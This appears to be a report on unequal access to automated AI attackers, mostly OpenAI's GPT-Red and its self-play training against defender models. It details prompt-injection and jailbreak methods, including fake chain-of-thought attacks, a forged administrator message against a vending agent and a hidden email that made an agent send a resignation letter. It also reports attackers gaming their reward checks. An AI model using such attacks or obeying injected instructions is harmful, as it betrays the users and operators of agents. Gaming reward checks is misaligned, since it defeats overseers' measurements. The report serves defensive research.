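# Unequal access to strong automated attackers among AI laboratories, open-weight developers and auditors

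## What automated attackers are, and who can use them

An automated attacker, or attack model, is an AI model that works with supporting software to search for inputs that make another AI model misbehave. The model under attack is called the target, or the defender when its developer trains it against the attacker. Developers use attack models to find weaknesses before someone hostile does, and to produce examples that teach the target to resist attacks. The clearest published case is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026 and uses only internally. Smaller developers, open-weight developers and outside auditors use weaker attackers.

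### Attack and defence

Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. For example, a museum might ask a few staff to try to talk its new ticket chatbot into promising free entry. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, defines red teaming a little more broadly, as structured testing that often uses an adversary's methods and also looks for unforeseen behaviour.

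A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a model is trained not to write insults, a user might still get one by asking for the villain's best line in a school play.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat, as when a customer tells a shop's support bot to forget its instructions and recommend a rival shop. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in content read by an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. For example, a recipe page might include an instruction to praise the author's bakery, written in white text on a white background, and an assistant summarising the page would then praise the bakery.

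People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is content that the model's safety training rules out, and an injection by its mechanism, which is text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Injections work because models do not reliably separate instructions they should trust from other text they receive. The user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, but is often the victim of an indirect injection. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scammer who hides an instruction in an email, which causes the assistant summarising it to show the mailbox's owner a malicious link.

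Hardening means making a model resist attacks. The main method is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacks that worked. For the recipe assistant, the developer would collect the pages that fooled it and train it on them, rewarding summaries that leave out the bakery. If the training works, the assistant also ignores hidden orders on pages that were not in its training.

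An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone may download, run and retrain. This means people can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. According to a summary by the think tank IISD, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

An auditor is any outside body that tests a developer's model or checks its safety claims, whether a company, a non-profit or a public institute. If the maker of the recipe assistant advertises that it ignores hidden text, an auditor might plant some and count how often the assistant follows it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" more narrowly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, to mean a rigorous check by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. They say most outside assessments today fall well short of that because they rely on public information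 and on products that anyone can use.

### Counting successes

Most evidence about attackers comes as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack works. These two rates can differ widely. If an attacker tries ten hidden messages on each of ten recipe pages, and exactly one message works on each of five pages, the attacker has succeeded in 5% of attempts and 50% of scenarios. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 2% of the time then has an 87% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts.

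In one experiment, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, reports the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded. In another, it reports the average success rate over all attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons between published success rates are worthless because the studies defined success differently or allowed different numbers of tries. The number of tries can also determine which attack looks better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the budgets of two attack methods reversed the ranking.

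A judge, usually another program, decides whether an attack worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automated judges on the same answers. For 520 answers from Llama-3, an open-weight model made by Meta, one judge put the success rate at 1.9% and another at 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. The first judge mostly missed fake news and fake reviews. The second flagged dozens of answers that the annotator had not counted, nearly all of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. For example, a judge that checks only whether an answer contains a refusal phrase counts an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla as a successful attack. Still, all eight judges scored the stronger of two attack methods at least 58 percentage points above the weaker one. The choice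 of judge may therefore explain a gap of a few points between two attackers, but probably not a gap of fifty.

### From people to models

Red teaming of AI began as manual work. In early 2022, OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the manual method, in which people write prompts and judge how bad the outputs are. People are good at noticing new kinds of problems. For example, testers of the spoken version of GPT-4o found that it sometimes produced speech that imitated the user's voice, which no one had intended.

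Manual testing is also slow. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who belong to that team, write that the number of products and the widening range of risks had made fully manual testing impractical. The team built a set of attack tools called PyRIT and released it to the public.

Training material is also scarce. A few hundred attacks are enough for a useful report to engineers but too few for a good training set, because a model can learn to recognise those attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Wallace and colleagues make this point about existing collections of attacks, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), gives it as a reason for automating. Human exercises take a long time to design and run, and they cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that training needs.

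Automated attackers could produce many attacks before they could produce varied ones. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (OpenAI, 2024) acknowledged that they tended either to repeat known tricks or to invent new ones that did not work. OpenAI's remedy at the time was to train a separate attacking model and reward it both for succeeding and for differing from its past attempts. People are still needed for some of the work. Bullwinkel and colleagues send answers about medicine or cybersecurity to human specialists because automated judges are less reliable there, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

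### Attacker, access and computing power

An outsider who wants to test or harden a model as thoroughly as a large laboratory does may lack any of three things. The first is the attacker itself. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA, to teams that have just built an office chatbot on an open-weight model. PyRIT is also free and includes several automated attack strategies from the research literature. But a framework like PyRIT is only as strong as the model that drives it. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that it can jailbreak a target automatically with "uncensored versions of powerful models like GPT-4", which a firm of ten people cannot easily obtain.

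Access to the target is a separate matter, and it comes in degrees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three:

- Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and read outputs, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced.
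- White-box access opens everything, including the freedom to retrain the model.

The degree of access matters because an attacker uses the result of each attempt to improve the next. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access to its targets as black-box, but in training it often also received the targets' word probabilities, which is grey-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. Some older methods typically need white-box access, which is fuller still, because they calculate how each small change to the input would shift the target's output. An attacker also needs the right version of the model, enough queries and enough time. An outsider with access only to the commercial product is constrained by its filters and usage limits, and cannot find weaknesses before release.

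An automated attacker needs computing power both for training and for each search. Searching takes a lot of computing because each attempt runs the target as well as the attacker, and a target that is an agent may have to work through a whole task. Success rates rise with the number of attempts, so a party that can run ten attempts per scenario will find fewer failures in the target than one that can run a thousand, even with the same attacker. OpenAI used about as much computing on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its recent commercial models.

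| Party | Attacker | Access to the target | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Trains its own from its best models | Complete for its own models, from early in development | Enough for a training run on the scale of a commercial model's |
| Small developer | Free tools such as garak and PyRIT, driven by a model it rents or downloads | Complete if it builds on open weights, black-box if it rents a model | Enough for scans, seldom for training an attacker |
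| Open-weight developer | Free tools, plus methods that need the target's parameters | Complete, as it is for everyone else after release | Anything from a university's to a large company's |
| Private auditor | Free tools and its own | Usually black-box, often for days | Small |
| Public institute | Free tools and its own | Sometimes before release, by agreement and briefly | Whatever its budget allows |

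The rows describe typical cases and overlap, since Meta is a large company that has released open-weight models. The last column has the weakest support, because OpenAI has published only a relative measure of what it spent, and the other entries are guesses based on the size of such organisations.

Solving one of the three shortages does not solve the others. An auditor who borrowed GPT-Red would still be limited by the number of queries and the time the laboratory allows. An open-weight developer has full access to its own model, but it may lack both an attacker good enough to find the model's weaknesses and the computing power to fix them.

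### Attacks on models and attacks on software

Attack models are easy to confuse with hacking models, which look for flaws in ordinary software. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber*, of 5 November 2026, describes a hacking model that finds exploitable flaws in programs and develops fixes. The company offers it to defenders it trusts. GPT-Red attacks language models instead, and no outsider has access to it.

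Microsoft's red team has found both kinds of weakness in AI products. One video-processing application contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software, with a flaw that an attacker could exploit with a specially made file to reach internal systems. The owners fixed this by installing a newer version and cutting that component off from the network. The email assistant that obeys a scammer's hidden order has no faulty component to replace, because its developers trained it to follow instructions and it follows the scammer's as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a tester can usually reproduce a software flaw, explain it and rank its severity, but when a prompt draws a harmful answer, the tester is unsure how often it would work again, why it worked, and what other prompts might work.

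A software company can send one patch to every customer, but adversarial training hardens only the model that goes through it. The training takes a large supply of attacks, so each developer needs either its own automated attacker or somebody else's attacks. Hacking models are still a useful precedent, because a laboratory has given approved outsiders access to these dangerous tools under conditions.

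### Who should hold them

There are four positions on who should have access to strong attack models. A laboratory that trains one could keep it to itself. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red and says it keeps malicious capabilities from adversaries. Laboratories could publish their attack models for anyone to use, including every developer and auditor. A shared service could run a strong attacker against outsiders' models and report the findings without releasing the attacker. Or public institutes could hold their own attack models and use them on behalf of developers, auditors and the public.

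The choice depends on how far and for how long outsiders' attackers lag behind those of the large laboratories. It also depends on how much robustness a developer loses by hardening a model against a weaker attacker, and on what an auditor can truthfully conclude when a weak attacker fails to break a model.

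## How laboratories build strong attackers: GPT-Red and its counterparts

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to attack other models, while training those models to resist it. Wallace and colleagues, who led the work, call this self-play, a term from game-playing programs that improve by playing against themselves. They mixed in some of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay honest and good at following instructions and using coding tools. People at OpenAI can still steer it with a few examples or general advice about what kind of attack to try.

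### How GPT-Red searches for an attack

GPT-Red works much as a human tester does, by trying an attack, looking at the result and revising. Suppose the target is an email assistant and GPT-Red controls the text of one incoming message. GPT-Red drafts the message in a file and submits the file to a tool. The tool places the draft in the inbox, runs the assistant, and returns a record of the assistant's actions, along with comments from judge models. GPT-Red then edits the file and tries again until it has a satisfactory attack or runs out of time.

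GPT-Red keeps the attack in a file, so it can change one sentence without rewriting the rest. It can also write short programs that produce many variants. In one exercise, the target held a secret PIN, and GPT-Red found it by narrowing down the possibilities over repeated queries, as in a number-guessing game.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether revising an attack works better than making many separate attempts. They took a model with no special attack training and gave it the same number of queries under both conditions. The model broke more of the test cases when it could see earlier results and build on them, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

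The rules limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker could plausibly do. It can change a single tool result or a small set of unprotected files. For example, it can replace one search result, but it cannot change how the search tool works or edit the file where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the text that its attack will replace.

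### The seven steps of self-play

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, such as summarising an inbox, and one defender from a pool.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the result of a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to post a password to an outside website. It also passes on some of what a real attacker might know.
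3. GPT-Red practises on the defender and submits a final attack. The program throws away the practice runs.
4. The program checks that the attack and the task are legitimate. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. The program works out each side's reward.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models, so that whatever earned a reward becomes more likely next time.

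Practice runs do not count, so an attack has to work again on a fresh run, and an attacker that only got lucky once in practice will usually earn nothing.

OpenAI made most of the tasks by converting ones it already used to train ordinary skills. The defenders browse the web, read email and calendars, call functions written by outside developers, and edit code. In each case the program interrupts the defender's work and lets GPT-Red rewrite one piece of what the defender is about to read. OpenAI thus got a wide range of realistic settings without inventing them, and the range grows whenever it adds new tasks for its commercial models.

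### Rewards and cheating

GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack reaches the goal within the rules. A defender earns a reward when it resists the attack and also finishes the user's task. If resisting were enough, an email assistant could earn the reward every time by refusing to open any email.

The scoring depends on the kind of attack. In direct injections, the defender must follow a rule that a simple program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and often one side wins exactly when the other loses. In jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

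Models that learn from rewards tend to exploit flaws in the scoring, so Wallace and colleagues added checks that void illegitimate attacks. Some checks are ordinary programs and others are language models. For example, they may reject a fake tool result that is too long or has the wrong format. In jailbreak training, they reject requests to translate harmful material that the user has already supplied, because the answer would tell the user nothing new. They also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly write. If GPT-Red replaces a document with an image, the image must keep the facts the defender needs for its task.

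These checks do not catch every false success. In one task, the defender had a rule against Unicode symbols, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. Any such reply failed the automatic check, so the attacker won without getting the defender to do anything harmful. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often used tricks like this. They judged the checks on indirect injections to be highly effective, but they based this on inspecting examples rather than measuring an error rate. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, for the tests it published in August 2026, OpenAI revised the grading of its direct-injection tasks to remove ambiguities. Some successes in earlier training runs were probably false.

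### Why one defender is not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few tricks, because the rewards gave it little incentive to explore once it had found something that worked. An attacker with such a narrow range trains a defender poorly, as does a small set of human attacks.

OpenAI's solution was to train the attacker against many defenders, including some that were very good at resisting particular kinds of attack. No single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its own weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues checked this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders that did not change during training. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender.

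The defenders also have to keep learning. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became better at beating the defender it trained against and worse at beating others. When both sides learned, the attacker's success rate rose as it found a new method and fell as the defender adapted. Early attacks ordered the target to disregard previous instructions. Later ones were more elaborate. In the best known, the fake chain of thought, the attacker writes text that resembles the target's private reasoning, and the target treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. Versions of the attacker from late in training were better than early versions at breaking almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just losing old methods as it learned new ones.

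In a smaller experiment on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers for training a defender: an existing model with a prompt, the same model with the query tool, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

GPT-Red's full training run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a commercial model. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented run for a safety purpose.

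### How well GPT-Red attacks

The best-known test replays a contest from late 2025, in which people wrote indirect injections against AI agents. OpenAI rebuilt the contest's scenarios, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

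Training explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better once it had the query tool. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models made the same number of queries. The contest also used scenarios fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything. The target, GPT-5.1, was fairly easy to attack because OpenAI had not yet used strong automated attackers to harden its models. Still, GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.5.

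A second test targeted a real product, Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders goods. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on, with three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the live agent. The published attack used false information to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

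This is good evidence that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real system. It is weaker evidence of how often they would work, because it involves only one agent, which the simulation closely matched. An attacker without such a simulation would have to experiment on the live machine, where someone might notice. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still in testing when it published the results.

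OpenAI ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, three times each on the same ten data-theft tasks. The target was a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model. Both attackers could choose which task to attempt next and use what they had learned on earlier ones. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on harder ones and needed less text to do so. The gap is also relevant to how far outsiders trail the laboratories, but ten tasks and three runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

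### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, its next commercial model, on injections from GPT-Red during reinforcement learning. Earlier models had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement. Either way, the improvement between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 reflects several generations of attackers, as well as any other changes OpenAI made to its training.

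The published results for GPT-5.6 look inconsistent at first:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed | Share of all attempts |
| GPT-Red on the replayed 2025 contest | Under 4% succeed | Share of all attempts |
| Strong attacks, task sets and a domain kept out of training | 50% to 89% resisted | Average resistance in each group |
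| Fake chain of thought | 95.9% resisted, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | Resistance to one kind of direct injection |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | 100% resisted, after correcting one grading error | Share of a fixed set of attacks |

The most important difference is which attacks are counted. To build one of the hard tests, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. A resistance of 50% to 89% means 11% to 50% of these attacks still worked. The 0.05% figure includes weak attacks and failed experiments as well as good ones.

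The kind of injection also matters. GPT-5.6 only has to follow a clear developer rule to resist a direct injection, but resisting an indirect one may require it to use facts from an email while ignoring instructions in the same email. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on direct injections much like those in the test, whereas the contest scenarios were new to it.

OpenAI added results for agents to its system card on 3 August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. Direct injections succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time, so indirect ones succeeded roughly 75 times as often.

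OpenAI calculates these rates per attempt, dividing the number of successes by the number of queries to the defender. The share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeds may be much higher. If it makes ten queries in every scenario, a rate of 3.77% could mean that it succeeds in about 4% of scenarios, if all ten queries work in each of them, or in as many as 38%, if only one does.

An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tools, gives some idea of that share. Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 selected indirect injections from its 2026 contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 27.0% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. Gray Swan chose the attacks, so a typical attacker would probably do worse. But given this result, it is hard to treat a 3.77% failure rate as near-immunity.

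GPT-5.6 resisted attacks much better than earlier models. On OpenAI's own collection of known attacks in search results and function calls, resistance rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests or losing abilities, but OpenAI found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6. After testing for unnecessary refusals, it concluded that the gains came from resisting malicious instructions.

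### What GPT-Red does less well

GPT-Red trained less on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks. It can make image attacks with OpenAI's image generator, and one successful attack used a convincing receipt with a malicious link. It can also build up a conversation with a target in stages. Wallace and colleagues still want to broaden its training in all three areas.

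GPT-5.6's results on jailbreaks suggest that these gaps matter. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested it with attackers that adapt over a whole conversation. OpenAI later assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks written by GPT-Red and other attack models. Sol resisted 59.0% of those about cybersecurity and GPT-5.5 resisted 57.0%. On high-risk biology, Sol resisted 5.8% and GPT-5.5 resisted 11.5%. These low scores don't show how the models perform in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the set to beat its earlier models and tested without the filters that protect the commercial product. Even so, a large gain against injections seems to have brought little or no gain against jailbreaks.

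Under GPT-Red's rules, the final injection usually goes into one place, such as a single message or tool result. A real attacker might control several web pages, or send an email one day and a calendar invitation the next. Tests built on these rules also reveal little about how well a model would resist such coordinated attacks.

### The attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI had described a more specialised attacker seven months earlier in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections against the Atlas browser agent, which can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. The model could test draft attacks in a simulator, which ran the agent and returned its actions and full reasoning.

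OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outside users. An attacker that can read it learns why an attempt failed, for instance because the agent noticed a suspicious address, and can fix that detail. An outsider would see only that the agent had ignored the message. OpenAI regards access to the reasoning as an advantage over hostile attackers, but auditors who use the public product lack that access too.

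The Atlas attacker could pursue goals that took the agent dozens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. The attacker used some strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not come up with. OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent on the attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

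The Atlas attacker used a search loop much like GPT-Red's but focused on a single product. OpenAI gave examples of what the Atlas attacker could do but no success rates, so there is no way to measure how much stronger GPT-Red is.

### The search for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI ran a separate search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, meaning jailbreaks that work on many forbidden requests without changes. The search took the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one NVIDIA A100 chip, or about 29 days on a thousand of them. Universal jailbreaks are especially dangerous because the person who finds one can reuse it or share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

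OpenAI combined several methods to find jailbreaks, including reinforcement learning and searches that refine an attack while testing it. Some jailbreaks get past a model's refusals but leave it confused and less capable, so OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. The jailbreak hardly affected Sol's performance. With the safeguards switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could complete 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and reduced that to 0%.

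The 0% figure applies to one jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI had given it unusually detailed access, including the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's very large in-house search had therefore left weaknesses that skilled outsiders with good access could find quickly.

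### Attackers for GPT-6

OpenAI continued to develop its attackers after GPT-Red. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, mentions new rounds of testing with "our latest internal red-teaming attackers" but does not name them. The system card describes Astra's training against injections as a larger-scale continuation of the GPT-Red approach, so the newer attackers may be improved versions of GPT-Red rather than a separate design.

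In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts and 99.99% of direct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 96.23% of indirect attempts, so the failure rate on these fell about eighteenfold. In Gray Swan's test, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two improvements are not strictly comparable because the tests use different attacks and count successes differently. But a developer that trains a model against its own attacker should expect the largest gains on attacks from that attacker, so a test by somebody else is a useful check.

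Resistance to jailbreaks also rose sharply. On the fixed set of attacks that had succeeded against earlier models, Astra resisted 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks and 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks. To test whether this resistance extended beyond the attackers used in training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attack model that had supplied no training data. It also tested Astra in long conversations with attackers unlike those used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

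In one part of OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks of Astra, running the target took an estimated 200,000 chip-hours. This estimate excludes the computing used to run the attackers and the rest of the search, so it does not show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says that GPT-Red and other newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing. The search found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added safeguards against them.

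### Anthropic, Google and published research

Anthropic reports results from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, Shade tried to hijack an agent that operates a computer through its screen. With additional safeguards switched off, Shade succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With the safeguards on, it still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. It never succeeded against an agent restricted to coding tools, with or without the safeguards.

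The first two figures also show that the attempts were not independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, Shade would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts, but it still failed in about a fifth of cases after 200. Some situations were apparently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts helped little in those.

Anthropic also trains its models to resist attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the usual adversarial training, which uses attacks from people, prompted models or real incidents. They cite work on defending Google's Gemini as an example of earlier automated attacks, which relied on prompted models or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings. Nobody has published a test of both companies' attackers and GPT-Red on the same target, so neither company's results show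 whether its attackers are weaker than GPT-Red.

The basic method predates OpenAI's work. Wallace and colleagues name two earlier projects, from 2023 and 2025, that also trained attackers and defenders against each other. They present scale as their main contribution, with many more kinds of tasks, a wider range of targets and far more computing power.

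## The case for withholding attack models and the case for publishing them

OpenAI deliberately trained malicious skills into GPT-Red and keeps the model in-house. The reason it gives in its announcement is that keeping the attacker separate from its products keeps those skills "out of the hands of adversarial actors".

Clem Delangue, by contrast, believes AI safety will come from open collaboration, "with broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He runs Hugging Face, whose site hosts open-weight models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Delangue was talking about AI in general, and his company benefits from openness, but the same argument can support publishing attack models.

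### The argument for secrecy

An attack model is dangerous partly because it works on so many targets. Wallace and colleagues wanted a "drop-in" attacker that could handle new models, new kinds of agent and new goals. For example, they wanted it to be able to write malicious Slack messages without having trained on them. Such an attacker would spare both OpenAI's staff and criminals the work of building a new one for every product. Someone who wanted a travel agency's assistant to reveal customers' passport numbers could give GPT-Red that goal and have it generate the wording.

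Publishing GPT-Red would help inexperienced attackers most. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios than the human contestants, so a beginner with GPT-Red might do better than a practised attacker without it. The beginner would still need to practise on the target, and hundreds of strange messages to a live agent might attract attention. But many companies build agents from commercial models that anyone can rent, so an attacker could practise on a private imitation first, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine.

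Defenders also can't fix every deployed agent at once. If a laboratory published a strong attack model, other developers would need time to train against it, and their customers would then need to switch to the new models. Until then, the old models would stay in use, and they can be much easier to attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against an older GPT-5 model, while fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6. Some open-weight models no longer have maintainers, so their users may never get a hardened version.

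OpenAI can reply to the charge of selfishness that it published the training method, described a new class of attack, and sells a model, GPT-5.6, that has trained against GPT-Red. However, GPT-5.6's resistance helps only people who use OpenAI's models. It doesn't help an accountancy firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers because its clients' records must stay there.

The published method may not help that firm's supplier much either. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, said that training a super-attacker from the idea is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", according to The Next Web. That difficulty supports OpenAI's decision to publish the method, since few criminals could use it. But few small developers could use it either, which weakens the claim that publishing the method gives the public much of the benefit of releasing the model.

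Secrecy can still be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers. Each month without a public GPT-Red gives some companies time to replace vulnerable agents. A laboratory can also publish a withheld model later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. That irreversibility is a good reason to wait if nobody knows how much harm a release would do. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, particularly if criminals are building attackers of their own.

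OpenAI also has a commercial reason to withhold GPT-Red's weights. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so publishing it would give competitors much of a valuable commercial model. It would also give everyone GPT-5.5's other abilities in a model whose training encourages attacks. A laboratory could avoid this by training an attacker from an open-weight model, but that attacker would probably be weaker.

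### The argument for release

Far more organisations need to defend AI agents than want to attack them. The defenders include model developers, the companies that build products on those models, and every hospital or bank that gives an agent access to its records. Each has its own tools, data and rules. An attack that fails on one agent may work on another, and one laboratory can't test them all.

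A single criminal group with a good attack model could target thousands of companies, while each company has to notice the tool, learn to use it and act on the results, which many won't do. Advocates of release therefore need to show that enough defenders would use a published attacker, and soon enough. The defenders best placed to use one are the companies that make widely used models and agent software, because their fixes reach many customers who don't know about red teaming.

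Restrictions on models can hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found during the July breach. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder and first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what they estimate would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the situation "the asymmetry problem", since no usage policy constrained the attacker. The company says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, but it advises other defenders to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves.

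This is fairly strong evidence that defenders sometimes need tools they control, but not that they need GPT-Red. Hugging Face got help from GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model that could read attack logs without refusing, and didn't have to publish an attack model to get it.

Advocates of release can also argue that outsiders need to be able to check AI companies' claims. If only OpenAI can run GPT-Red, only OpenAI can check its claim that GPT-5.6 resists 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Outside testers already depend heavily on the companies they test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection with a cap on its use. Having their own attacker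 would remove one source of dependence for testers, but it wouldn't give them more time or a higher cap.

Outsiders can find important weaknesses without a laboratory's attacker. In an account of its work with government institutes, OpenAI writes that the UK AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks against the systems that monitor conversations. The institute found these jailbreaks through manual and automated attacks, and OpenAI used them to improve its monitoring. But the institute had skilled staff and custom test arrangements, which small auditors usually lack. The result is therefore good evidence for outside testing, but it is ambiguous evidence for publishing attack models.

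OpenAI accepts part of the case for sharing tools when it discusses ordinary hacking. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage, and calls for "putting advanced AI into defenders' hands". An earlier OpenAI cybersecurity plan argued for giving trusted users wider access to defensive tools. The same reasoning could apply to GPT-Red, since developers of AI agents are defenders too, but it would justify access for approved developers and auditors rather than a public download.

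### What anyone can already use

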